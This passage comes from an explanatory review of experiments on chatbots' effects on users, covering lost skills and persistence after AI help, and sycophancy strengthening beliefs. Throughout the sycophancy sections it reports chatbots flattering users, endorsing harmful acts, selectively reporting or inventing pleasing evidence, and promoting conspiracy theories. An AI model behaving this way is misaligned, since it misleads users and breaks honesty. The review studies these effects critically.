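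The study would also need a comparison group, since people make mistakes without chatbots too. Researchers could pay a randomly chosen group to use only search engines, books and other people for the same period, and count their errors in the same way. If chatbot users acted on fewer false answers overall, and no more of the serious ones, there would be much less reason to worry about over-reliance on present models. If they made fewer small mistakes but more of the serious ones, chatbots would be causing real harm despite the better average.

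A second experiment could test complacency directly. Researchers would give people a chatbot that answered harmless questions correctly 80%, 95% or 99% of the time. After several weeks, every version would make the same few mistakes. If people who had used the most accurate version caught far fewer of them, developers would have reason to worry that users will miss the errors that remain as chatbots improve.

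## Does help from a chatbot reduce later effort and skill?

People who accept a chatbot's correct answers may get less practice, and so become less able or less willing to work without it. This is a separate problem from accepting a wrong answer, which is a mistake but may leave the person as capable as before. More accurate chatbots would reduce such mistakes but could make the loss of skill and effort worse. Researchers study this loss by taking the chatbot away and testing people alone.

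### Giving up after ten minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 Americans that tested whether brief help makes people give up sooner. In the first, people solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group had a GPT-5 chatbot for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the result. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay did not depend on the results. The second trial repeated the first with some improvements, and the third used reading comprehension.

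| | People analysed | Solved alone (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% / 74% (*d* = −0.45) | 20% / 11% (*d* = 0.27) |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% / 77% (*d* = −0.20) | 10% / 7% (*d* = 0.10) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% (*d* = −0.42) | 8% / 1% (*d* = 0.42) |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could meet that threshold by copying the chatbot's answers. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only six of the 191 in the AI group. In the second trial, the researchers screened everyone with a pretest before the chatbot appeared. The effect on solving was less than half as large as in the first trial, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

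The trials counted skipped problems as wrong. If people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, giving up would explain about half of the drop in each trial.

It is less clear that anyone lost an ability they already had. The control group had just practised on 11 or 12 problems, and one of the three final fraction problems was a repeat from that practice, so the AI group may only have missed the benefit of practice. In the second trial, people who had asked the chatbot for answers did 11 percentage points worse on the final problems than on the pretest, but the final problems were harder.

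In the second trial, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. How people used the chatbot may not fully explain this difference, because they chose how to use it. Those who ignored it solved 89%, 12 percentage points more than the control group, even though both had practised alone. They probably differed in ways the pretest missed, such as motivation.

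Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make ordinary effort feel slow, and that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they can do. The trials didn't test either explanation. Some participants may have stopped trying because they were annoyed at losing the chatbot and had no money at stake.

### Learning something new

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early trial, which took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. It involved nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes, over four 90-minute mathematics sessions (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a tutor version designed to protect learning by giving teacher-written hints, and some without AI. The ordinary chatbot improved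 practice scores by 48% and the tutor version by 127%, according to an abstract reproduced in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. When students then worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutor version offset at least part of this harm.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study for Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar loss among working programmers. They gave 52 people up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an assistant running GPT-4o that could write all the code. According to Anthropic's summary, the group with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz taken immediately afterwards without AI, compared with 67% for the other group (*d* = 0.74). The group with the assistant was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent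 up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. The researchers also used screen recordings to sort the AI users into six small groups. The groups that asked for explanations or stuck to conceptual questions (12 people in total) each averaged 65% or more on the quiz, while those that relied on the assistant to write or repair code (also 12 people) each averaged below 40%. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two more studies, but neither analysis can show that the way people used AI caused the difference.

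A third trial found that an ordinary chatbot helped. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI while studying and writing scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others (0.28 standard deviations). Some of them broke the rules during this test, which may explain about a fifth of the gain. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, they were still ahead by 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations), although this narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.068).

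Participants' goals may explain much of the difference between these trials. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told people to finish as fast as they could. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, warned them that a test would follow, and gave them a lottery ticket for each correct answer. Their students spent as long on the work with AI as without it, but with AI they wrote less and read more. The skills also differed. A chatbot can explain what gene editing is, but people may need to make mistakes themselves to learn to find errors in code.

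### Tutors that give hints

A chatbot that gives hints leaves part of the work to the learner. If asked to add 2/3 and 1/4, it might ask which number both 3 and 4 divide into. The learner still has to find 12, convert the fractions and add them.

Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly steered some learners towards getting hints rather than answers, while others used the same AI tool more freely. In four of them, steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the fifth, students learned no more from a tutor that guided them step by step than from ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but did not improve their exam results. Because the researchers assigned the steering at random, these experiments are better evidence than comparisons between people who chose for themselves whether to ask for hints or answers.

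Other trials compared AI tutors with human tutors or ordinary study:

- *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the education company Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Pupils did at least as well with Google's tutoring model as with human tutors. However, expert tutors checked every message and made more than trivial changes to nearly a quarter of them.
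- *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. "Equivalent" meant a difference of no more than a quarter of a standard deviation.
- *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared an AI tutor with normal revision for science exams taken at 16 in England. Pupils with the tutor scored 2.56 marks higher, an effect of 0.33 standard deviations. But 31% of the 929 pupils missed the final test, and more of them came from the control group.

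Calling a chatbot a tutor does not guarantee any of this. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) discusses a trial with 2,379 students at an American public university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in the course's online system by 0.90. The researchers suggest that the tutor displaced activities that had been helping students learn. A pupil may therefore lose by using a tutor in place of exercises, though they may gain if it replaces staring at a revision guide.

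Averaging these results hides that difference. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 earlier studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, but the studies tested very different tools against very different alternatives. An earlier, much-cited meta-analysis claimed benefits from ChatGPT, but the journal retracted it (404 Media, *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*).

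### From minutes to years

Most of the trials that found harm tested people within the hour, but a small difference straight after practice can vanish in a week, or grow if people keep avoiding practice. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) tested beginners a week after they had learned programming with or without Codex, an early code generator. Those who had used Codex did slightly better, but the difference was not significant. By contrast, Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had done coursework with AI showed lasting losses. *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) followed students for seven weeks and found that lasting learning depended on how later practice with AI was organised. All the students had used AI at the start, so the study can't show how they would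 have done without it.

The longest and most alarming study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), is observational rather than randomised. It used up to 30 months of records on 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one Chinese county, and compared changes in pupils' scores after they first used AI with changes over the same period among pupils who never did. After six to ten months, users' homework scores were 18% higher and each assignment took 19 minutes less, but their scores on monthly exams without AI were 20% lower. Over two years, losses on entrance exams grew to 24% for high school and 18% for college.

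About four-fifths of the users seemed to be outsourcing their homework, since they finished faster than the quickest non-users and still got high marks. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users scored similarly on exams. This fits the pattern in the trials, although pupils again chose how to use AI.

The size of the effect is hard to believe. A fall of 20% was 1.4 standard deviations, while the median effect in 747 randomised trials of educational programmes, cited by Contractor and Reyes, was 0.10. Part of the reason is that averaging a pupil's marks across subjects makes the standard deviation smaller. On the scale of a single subject the effect is about half as large, still far above that median. The study also relies on pupils' own reports of when they started using AI, although teachers had told them to check the registration dates in their AI tools first. And pupils who were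 losing interest in school may have been more likely to start. Strömberg and colleagues reply that users and non-users had almost identical scores beforehand, and that only five pupils who weren't using AI ever had so large a fall over six months. That makes ordinary setbacks an unlikely explanation, but the study used records from only one county and was not a randomised trial.

*The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay about the Chinese study, argues that AI is fundamentally harmful to learning and that the damage may be impossible to repair. Its best point is that careful use was rare. Strömberg told its author that only 20 AI users had ever averaged 75 minutes or more on homework, each in a single month. But the study can't support the claim about permanence, because pupils were still using AI when they took the exams and nobody measured how quickly they would catch up if they stopped. The loss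 after five months of use also shrank from about 25% for pupils in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025.

| | Time with AI | Test without AI | Result for AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | About 10 minutes | Immediately | Worse |
| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | Immediately | Worse |
| Codex trial | Training sessions | One week later | No clear difference |
| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes | One week later | Probably better |
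| Strömberg and colleagues | Months or years | During continued use | Much worse |

These studies mainly cover people who were still learning. Evidence that experts lose established skills is thinner. The main example is the fall in detection rates in Polish colonoscopies done without AI, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that other changes over the same period could explain it. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Experts may learn from good drafts because they can already tell what makes a draft good.

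### When giving up a skill is reasonable

People often let skills lapse when a tool makes them unnecessary. Suppose keeping up a skill takes 20 hours of practice a year, and the AI is unavailable twice a year, each time adding three hours to an unpractised person's work. Giving up the practice saves a net 14 hours a year. But if a patient could die on one of those two occasions, the time saved is not worth the loss of skill.

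Losing a skill matters more if people need it to supervise the AI. Shen and Tamkin expect remembering the exact wording of code to matter less, but think people will still need to read code, find errors and understand how a program works. Their quiz tested those three skills and left out writing code, so the loss they found can't be dismissed as forgotten details. How much that loss matters depends on how often AI makes mistakes that other AI systems miss and a competent person would catch. As models improve, such mistakes may become rare in routine programming long before they do in medicine.

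Lacking a basic skill matters more for children than for adults, because children need it to learn later material. Liu and colleagues point out that pupils need fractions to learn algebra, even if a calculator can do the arithmetic. An accountant who has forgotten how to divide fractions has lost little, but a 12-year-old who never learned may be unable to follow the next three years of mathematics.

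Liu and colleagues measured only whether people gave up on the same kind of problem, minutes after losing the chatbot's help. None of these trials tested whether the effect spreads to other activities. If ten minutes of easy answers made people less persistent at everything, that would be a serious harm even with a perfect chatbot. Persistence is harder to replace than any particular skill, because a chatbot cannot practise the violin or sit through a difficult conversation for someone.

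Giving up a skill is also reasonable only if people know they are doing it. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the real effect. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0 points, which was close to the real effect. The Chinese pupils had less chance to judge the effect well at first, because their homework marks rose even though they were learning less.

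### A trial long enough to show lasting loss

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled studies can measure learning but only on a small scale, while data from AI products cover far more people but don't show what they learn. A better study would randomly assign classes or teams of new employees to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that gives hints first, or no chatbot, for at least a year. Researchers would test everyone without AI every few months and include an unrelated task to see whether people had become quicker to give up in general.

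At the end, everyone would stop using AI for a month and practise the skill. If the chatbot group caught up in a few afternoons, the loss would matter little for most purposes. If they were still behind after a month, or could no longer follow more advanced material, the evidence for lasting harm would be much stronger. A parallel trial with experienced workers could show whether people lose skills they already have.

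The main obstacle is getting participants to stick to their assigned group. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. If the same happened in a year-long trial, and 20% of the chatbot group never used theirs, a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations would shrink to a measured difference of 0.09. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 1,900 people in each group instead of 390, and even more if they assigned whole classes rather than individuals.

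## Does a chatbot's agreement strengthen what people already believe?

People who discuss an opinion with a chatbot may become surer of it than the evidence warrants. There is good evidence that chatbots agree too readily, but experiments conflict on whether their agreement influences people. In some experiments, chatbots that researchers had told to be agreeable made people surer of themselves. Ordinary chatbots often did not, and in one large experiment they moved people away from their first inclination.

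### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. A language model classified the replies, and the researchers calculated how often a reply explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. They left out replies that took no clear position. They used three sets of messages:

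- On 3,027 general requests for advice, models affirmed the user's action 48% more than people did. The human rate was 39%.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, models affirmed the writer in 51% of cases. The researchers had picked only posts whose writers the forum judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate was zero.
- On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, models affirmed the act in 47% of cases.

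The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported this as "49 percent more likely", but the figure appears to be the average gap in percentage points across the first two sets, since a percentage increase over a human rate of zero can't be calculated. If so, models affirmed about 87% of the actions in the general requests, more than twice the human rate.

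The other two figures need more caution. A typical model took a clear position on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements and endorsed 47% of those, or roughly 10% of the total. A model that answered at random would score about 50% on the Reddit posts, so the 51% shows that models often disagree with the forum, but not that they lean towards the user. To show that, researchers would also need posts whose writers the forum judged not to be at fault.

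The biologist Shaoshuai Meng questioned the comparison between chatbots and people in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (Meng, 2026). Meng argued that highly rated comments from strangers may not reflect how people treat one another in ordinary life, and that humans "are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Simanaitis, 2026). Meng also warned that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

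In their published response, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human baseline is right, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen people with no stake in the dispute because users often see AI as neutral, and they got similar results with paid online workers. They left open whether close friends would agree with the user more or less than strangers do. Meng's point matters for deciding whether chatbots are worse than the people they might replace, but it has less bearing on how agreement affects the user, which Cheng and colleagues tested separately.

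### Agreement in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or said they were in the wrong. The first experiment also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. In all three experiments, participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things.

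The table shows how far people who got the endorsing reply differed from those who got the critical one.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 points (62%) | −1.34 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, source varied | 801 | +1.55 points (43%) | −1.04 points (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

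Judging by the confidence intervals, the effects in the live chat were about *d* = 0.6 for feeling in the right and 0.25 for repair. In letters to the other person, 75% of people who got criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got endorsement.

Neither a warm tone nor the supposed author changed these effects. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Agreement had more influence on people who saw the adviser as objective. Endorsing replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain their influence.

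Participants rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot 6–9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. If users trust a chatbot more for agreeing with them, they are unlikely to notice that its agreement is a problem.

The main weakness is that every participant got either endorsement or disapproval. In the live chat, the average rating for being in the right was about 5.2 after endorsement and 4.2 after criticism. If people would have rated themselves 5.2 without any chatbot, then agreement had no effect and criticism caused the whole difference. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral reply, but found that readers often took it as approval. In the third experiment, nobody checked who had actually been in the wrong, so some participants may have been correct to think they were in the right, and some who became more willing to apologise may have had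 nothing to apologise for.

### The same question with a neutral chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), a team that also included Cheng and Lee, supplied the missing comparison with a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They made the neutral version by using a second pass by a language model to remove validating language from the replies. In a supplementary preregistered study, 1,099 people each had one conversation about a conflict scenario. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

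If the researchers split the sample evenly between the two chatbots, they had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations, so an effect as large as those in the live chat would probably have shown up. But the two studies measured different things. Someone can feel more justified, or less inclined to apologise, without blaming the other person more.

The same team followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those in the chatbot groups had up to 12 conversations about personal dilemmas. The researchers chose dilemmas where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic chatbot were surer of their views than people with one that challenged them, but not detectably surer than people with the neutral one. Their intellectual humility, or readiness to accept that they might be wrong, was also no lower (*d* =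 0.01). This suggests that much of the gap in the earlier experiments came from criticism making people less sure, rather than agreement making them surer.

### Political opinions

Politics is a harder test, because people have usually heard the arguments and taken a side. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 Americans. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 people discussed gun control with GPT-4o. Depending on the participant's group, the researchers told the chatbot to validate the person's view, told it to challenge that view, or gave it no instructions. A control group chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, extended this to abortion, immigration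 and healthcare.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and made people 4.04 points more certain of them. The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. The uninstructed chatbot had no significant effect on extremity, although the researchers had expected one.

These shifts are small, but they came from one short conversation about subjects on which people rarely change their minds. They are better evidence about the effect of agreement than the quarrel experiments, because the control group got neither agreement nor criticism on the issue. They do not show that an ordinary chatbot has the same effect.

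The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of flattery and information separately. Some chatbots offered facts for or against the person's view, while others only validated or disagreed. The agreeable chatbot left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable one only when the chatbots supplied facts. People's views hardened because of the one-sided facts, while validation accounted for their enjoyment of the conversation. A chatbot that stopped flattering people but still selected facts that supported their views might therefore reinforce beliefs just as much.

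People also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. After talking to an agreeable one, they were more likely to rate themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for this effect on self-ratings over three weeks and found no significant difference between the sycophantic and neutral chatbots (*d* = 0.06).

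### How small nudges could become a firm false belief

The people in the clinical cases of delusion often talked to a chatbot for weeks, far longer than anyone in these experiments. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine whether many small nudges could add up to near-certainty in a false belief. The model's imaginary user is an ideal Bayesian, someone who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. On hearing new evidence, this user multiplies the odds of a claim by how many times likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

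Suppose the user wonders whether a supplement improves sleep, and in fact it does not. Studies of it are noisy. If it worked, three in five would be favourable, and since it doesn't, two in five are. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. A user who is 60% confident that the supplement works says so 60% of the time, and otherwise says that it doesn't.
2. The bot draws two studies at random.
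3. The bot reports one result. An impartial bot picks one of the two at random. A sycophantic bot reports whatever will most increase the user's confidence in the opinion they just stated, and invents a result if neither study fits.
4. The user updates, and the next round starts from the new belief.

Suppose the user is 50% confident that the supplement works and remarks that it probably does. The bot draws one favourable study and one unfavourable study, and reports the favourable one. The user, who thinks the bot picked at random, multiplies the odds by (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5. Even odds become 1.5 to 1, or 60%. The user is now more likely to voice the same opinion and get another favourable study. That would raise the odds to 2.25 to 1, or 69%. Once the user has heard 12 more favourable reports than unfavourable ones, their confidence passes 99%, the level that Chandra and colleagues call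 a catastrophic spiral.

The loop turns early opinions into convictions, whether or not they are right. The bot has no goal of selling the supplement, and if the user had begun by doubting it, the same bot would have reported the unfavourable study and nudged them towards the truth.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, meaning the share of the bot's replies chosen to please the user. Spirals were very rare with an impartial bot (under 1% by the arithmetic above), but half of the simulated users spiralled when the bot always chose replies to please them. Even 10% sycophancy raised the rate significantly. A bot that made up random results also misled some users, but fewer, because its errors did not depend on the user's opinion.

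### Why truthfulness and warnings do not fully protect the user

Now suppose the bot can report only real results but picks the one that will please the user most. When the user says the supplement works, the bot reports a favourable study whenever at least one of the two is favourable, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). An impartial bot would report a favourable study 40% of the time. A believer therefore hears mostly favourable evidence about a useless product, even though every reported result is real.

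When the user voices doubt, the truthful bot reports an unfavourable study 84% of the time, which still gives the truth an advantage. If the bot always picks the study that will please the user, a user who is less than about 71% confident in the supplement drifts back towards the truth on average, while a more confident one drifts further away. Three favourable reports in a row raise a user's confidence from 50% to 77%, above that threshold. In the simulations, spirals were rarer with truthful bots than with inventive ones, but still became more common as sycophancy increased.

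Chandra and colleagues also gave the user a warning. This informed user knows how a sycophantic bot picks its replies but has to estimate from the conversation how often it is sycophantic. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the bot agreed so often that users noticed and stopped believing it. Truthful bots were harder to detect and misled informed users more than inventive bots did. With truthful bots, spirals were above the baseline whenever at least 20% of replies were sycophantic.

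A warning cannot solve the problem completely, because even a user who knows that the bot always picks the most pleasing true result should learn something from a favourable report. The report shows that at least one of the two studies was favourable, which happens 84% of the time if the supplement works and 64% of the time if it does not. The user should therefore raise their confidence that it works from 50% to about 57%. An unlucky run of such reports can still mislead them.

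The remaining danger is small, though, because probability theory limits how often a perfect reasoner can become confident in a false belief. If the user starts at even odds and has an accurate idea of the range of possible bots, at most about one conversation in 99, on average across that range, can ever bring them to 99% confidence in the false belief. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a slight increase matters when a billion people use chatbots.

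### Which assumptions produce the spiral

The uninformed user reasons perfectly from the false premise that the bot reports a random sample of the evidence. Without that premise, the spiral mostly disappears. The spiral also depends partly on the user treating every reply as new, independent evidence. A user who recognised that the tenth favourable study was the first one in different words would stop updating their beliefs.

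The user also learns from nobody else, whereas a friend who had tried the supplement, or a week of bad sleep, could change a real user's mind. The user also starts with no view. Someone who began 90% sure that the supplement was useless would need 17 more favourable reports than unfavourable ones, rather than the 12 needed by someone with no view. Chandra and colleagues find that a stronger initial belief in the truth makes spirals rarer but doesn't change the pattern across bots.

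The realistic level of sycophancy is uncertain too. Chandra and colleagues put it at 50–70%, based on tests by Fanous and colleagues in mathematics and medicine. But Iyer explains that those tests also counted cases in which a user's objection moved the model to a correct answer. The model switched from right to wrong in only 14.7% of cases.

Chandra and colleagues treat the ideal reasoner as a best case, so if it is vulnerable, real people should be too. This argument is persuasive for people who trust a chatbot and consult nobody else. But real people also get bored, ignore what they hear and ask others, which could make them safer than the ideal reasoner. The model shows that sycophancy can produce a spiral without any irrationality or mental illness, but it cannot show how often this happens.

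### A test with number sequences

Batista and Griffiths (2026) reached a similar conclusion mathematically in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, then tested it. In their account, a chatbot picks examples that fit the user's guess, and the user mistakes them for independent evidence. On average, users' beliefs get no closer to the truth, but each user becomes more confident in their own guess.

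In the experiment, 557 people tried to discover a rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence in it and got a new sequence from a chatbot running GPT-5.1.

| How the chatbot picked sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
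|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Told to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Told to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot performed much like the one told to confirm people's guesses. That supports the idea that the examples users see can keep them stuck, even if every example is valid. But this may not be sycophancy in the usual sense, since a model that offers 8-10-12 after 2-4-6 may just be continuing an obvious pattern. In a fifth group, the researchers told the chatbot to praise people enthusiastically, and 11.8% of that group found the rule, about twice the share with the ordinary chatbot. Every group used a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether the ordinary one left people worse off than thinking alone.

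### When a chatbot pulls people back

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared decisions made with and without a chatbot. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a pool of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger or how to split money between savings and shares. People first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, they were then randomly assigned to go straight to their final choice, talk to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or talk to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

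The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. Yet it brought the choices of people leaning in opposite directions closer together. If they had taken those considerations at face value, they should have ended up further apart. Without a chatbot, the two groups' choices differed by about 1.03 standard deviations, and the ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. Of 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that the gap would widen.

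With the more agreeable chatbot, 77% of considerations supported the person's leaning, and the gap was almost as wide as with no chatbot. The extra sycophancy therefore removed nearly all the benefit of advice but did not make people more extreme.

Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something useful even from slanted advice and allowed for the slant. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. People who used AI at least weekly moved away from their leaning more than others did, which suggests that they had learned to discount its agreement. But most of the decisions were unfamiliar and the stakes were low, and a newly formed leaning about an invented budget is easier to give up than a grievance against a brother.

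Participants in the experiment also found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which suggests that users do not always want more agreement. This does not contradict the preference that Cheng and colleagues found, because their participants were comparing agreement with disapproval. People may like some validation but find more of it tiresome.

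### Conspiracy theories

Chatbots can also weaken firmly held beliefs. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with an AI substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories they had named themselves (*d* = 0.79 and 1.15 in two experiments). In *Just the Facts* (2026), they repeated the procedure with 2,193 people to find out why it worked. Participants described a theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, then talked to a chatbot instructed to argue against it.

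In the first new experiment, average belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale, from 80.5 to 69.6. In the second, it fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 among people who talked to the chatbot about something else. Of those who started on the "true" side of the scale, 23.1% ended on the "false" side, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

The researchers then changed one feature at a time. Belief fell about as much when people knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, when they thought of the exchange as a debate, and when the chatbot's replies were half as long. A single tailored message produced about 79% of the effect. The only change that made a clear difference was removing facts and reasoned argument, which cut the fall to 3.8 points.

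These results do not show what happens when a believer chats with an ordinary assistant, because the chatbot was told to disagree. In a variant closer to ordinary use, the researchers told the chatbot to inform people rather than persuade them, and belief still fell by 11.6 points. This counts against the idea that firm believers only want validation, and suggests that an assistant can help by presenting good evidence plainly.

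Chatbots can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 people talked to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. In the first experiment, a chatbot arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points, and one arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. People rated the arguments for the theory as stronger, perhaps because they supported a view people already found plausible.

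When the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief by 4.6 points. This chatbot is roughly a real-life version of the truthful but selective bot in the spiralling model, and both did some harm, though less than a bot free to lie. The comparison is imperfect because about 6% of this chatbot's claims were still false. In the first experiment, people also talked to a chatbot that corrected the false claims, and their belief fell below its starting level. New false beliefs may therefore be easy to reverse if somebody challenges them soon, but a chatbot that always agrees will not challenge them.

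### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of comparison.

| Study | Chatbot tested | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Told to endorse the user | Disapproving chatbot | Surer they were right, less willing to repair |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Told to affirm the user | Neutral chatbot | No more blame, no less perspective-taking |
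| Rathje and colleagues | Told to validate the user | Chat about pets | Slightly more extreme, more certain |
| Rathje and colleagues | Ordinary | Chat about pets | No significant change in extremity |
| Batista and Griffiths | Ordinary | Random examples | Fewer found the rule, more confident |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary | No chatbot | Moved away from first leaning |

A chatbot that agrees with everything people say leaves them more certain of their beliefs than one that criticises them. This doesn't show that it leaves them more certain than if they had never asked a chatbot, and the evidence for that is weaker.

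The information available to the chatbot probably matters as well. A model's training data includes a great deal about the moon landing, so it can supply facts that someone who doubts the landing has never heard. But its only information about a user's quarrel with their sister is what the user has typed. Even a model with no bias towards the user would have only one side of the story, so its agreement would add little beyond a feeling of confirmation. If this is right, chatbots should correct people most on well-documented public questions and reinforce their beliefs most in private disputes and suspicions. No experiment has tested that directly. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear difference between moral and other decisions, but their chatbot always received a description of the problem.

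Finally, these conversations were short. The live chat about conflicts lasted eight rounds, and the decisions experiment averaged about nine messages. The suspicions of being watched that Sharma and colleagues found in conversations with Claude grew over far longer exchanges. The chatbot in the three-week study started afresh each time, whereas a product with a memory could carry a belief from one conversation to the next. The null results are therefore reassuring about brief chats, but they are much weaker evidence about someone who discusses the same suspicion with a chatbot every night.

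### What would settle the question

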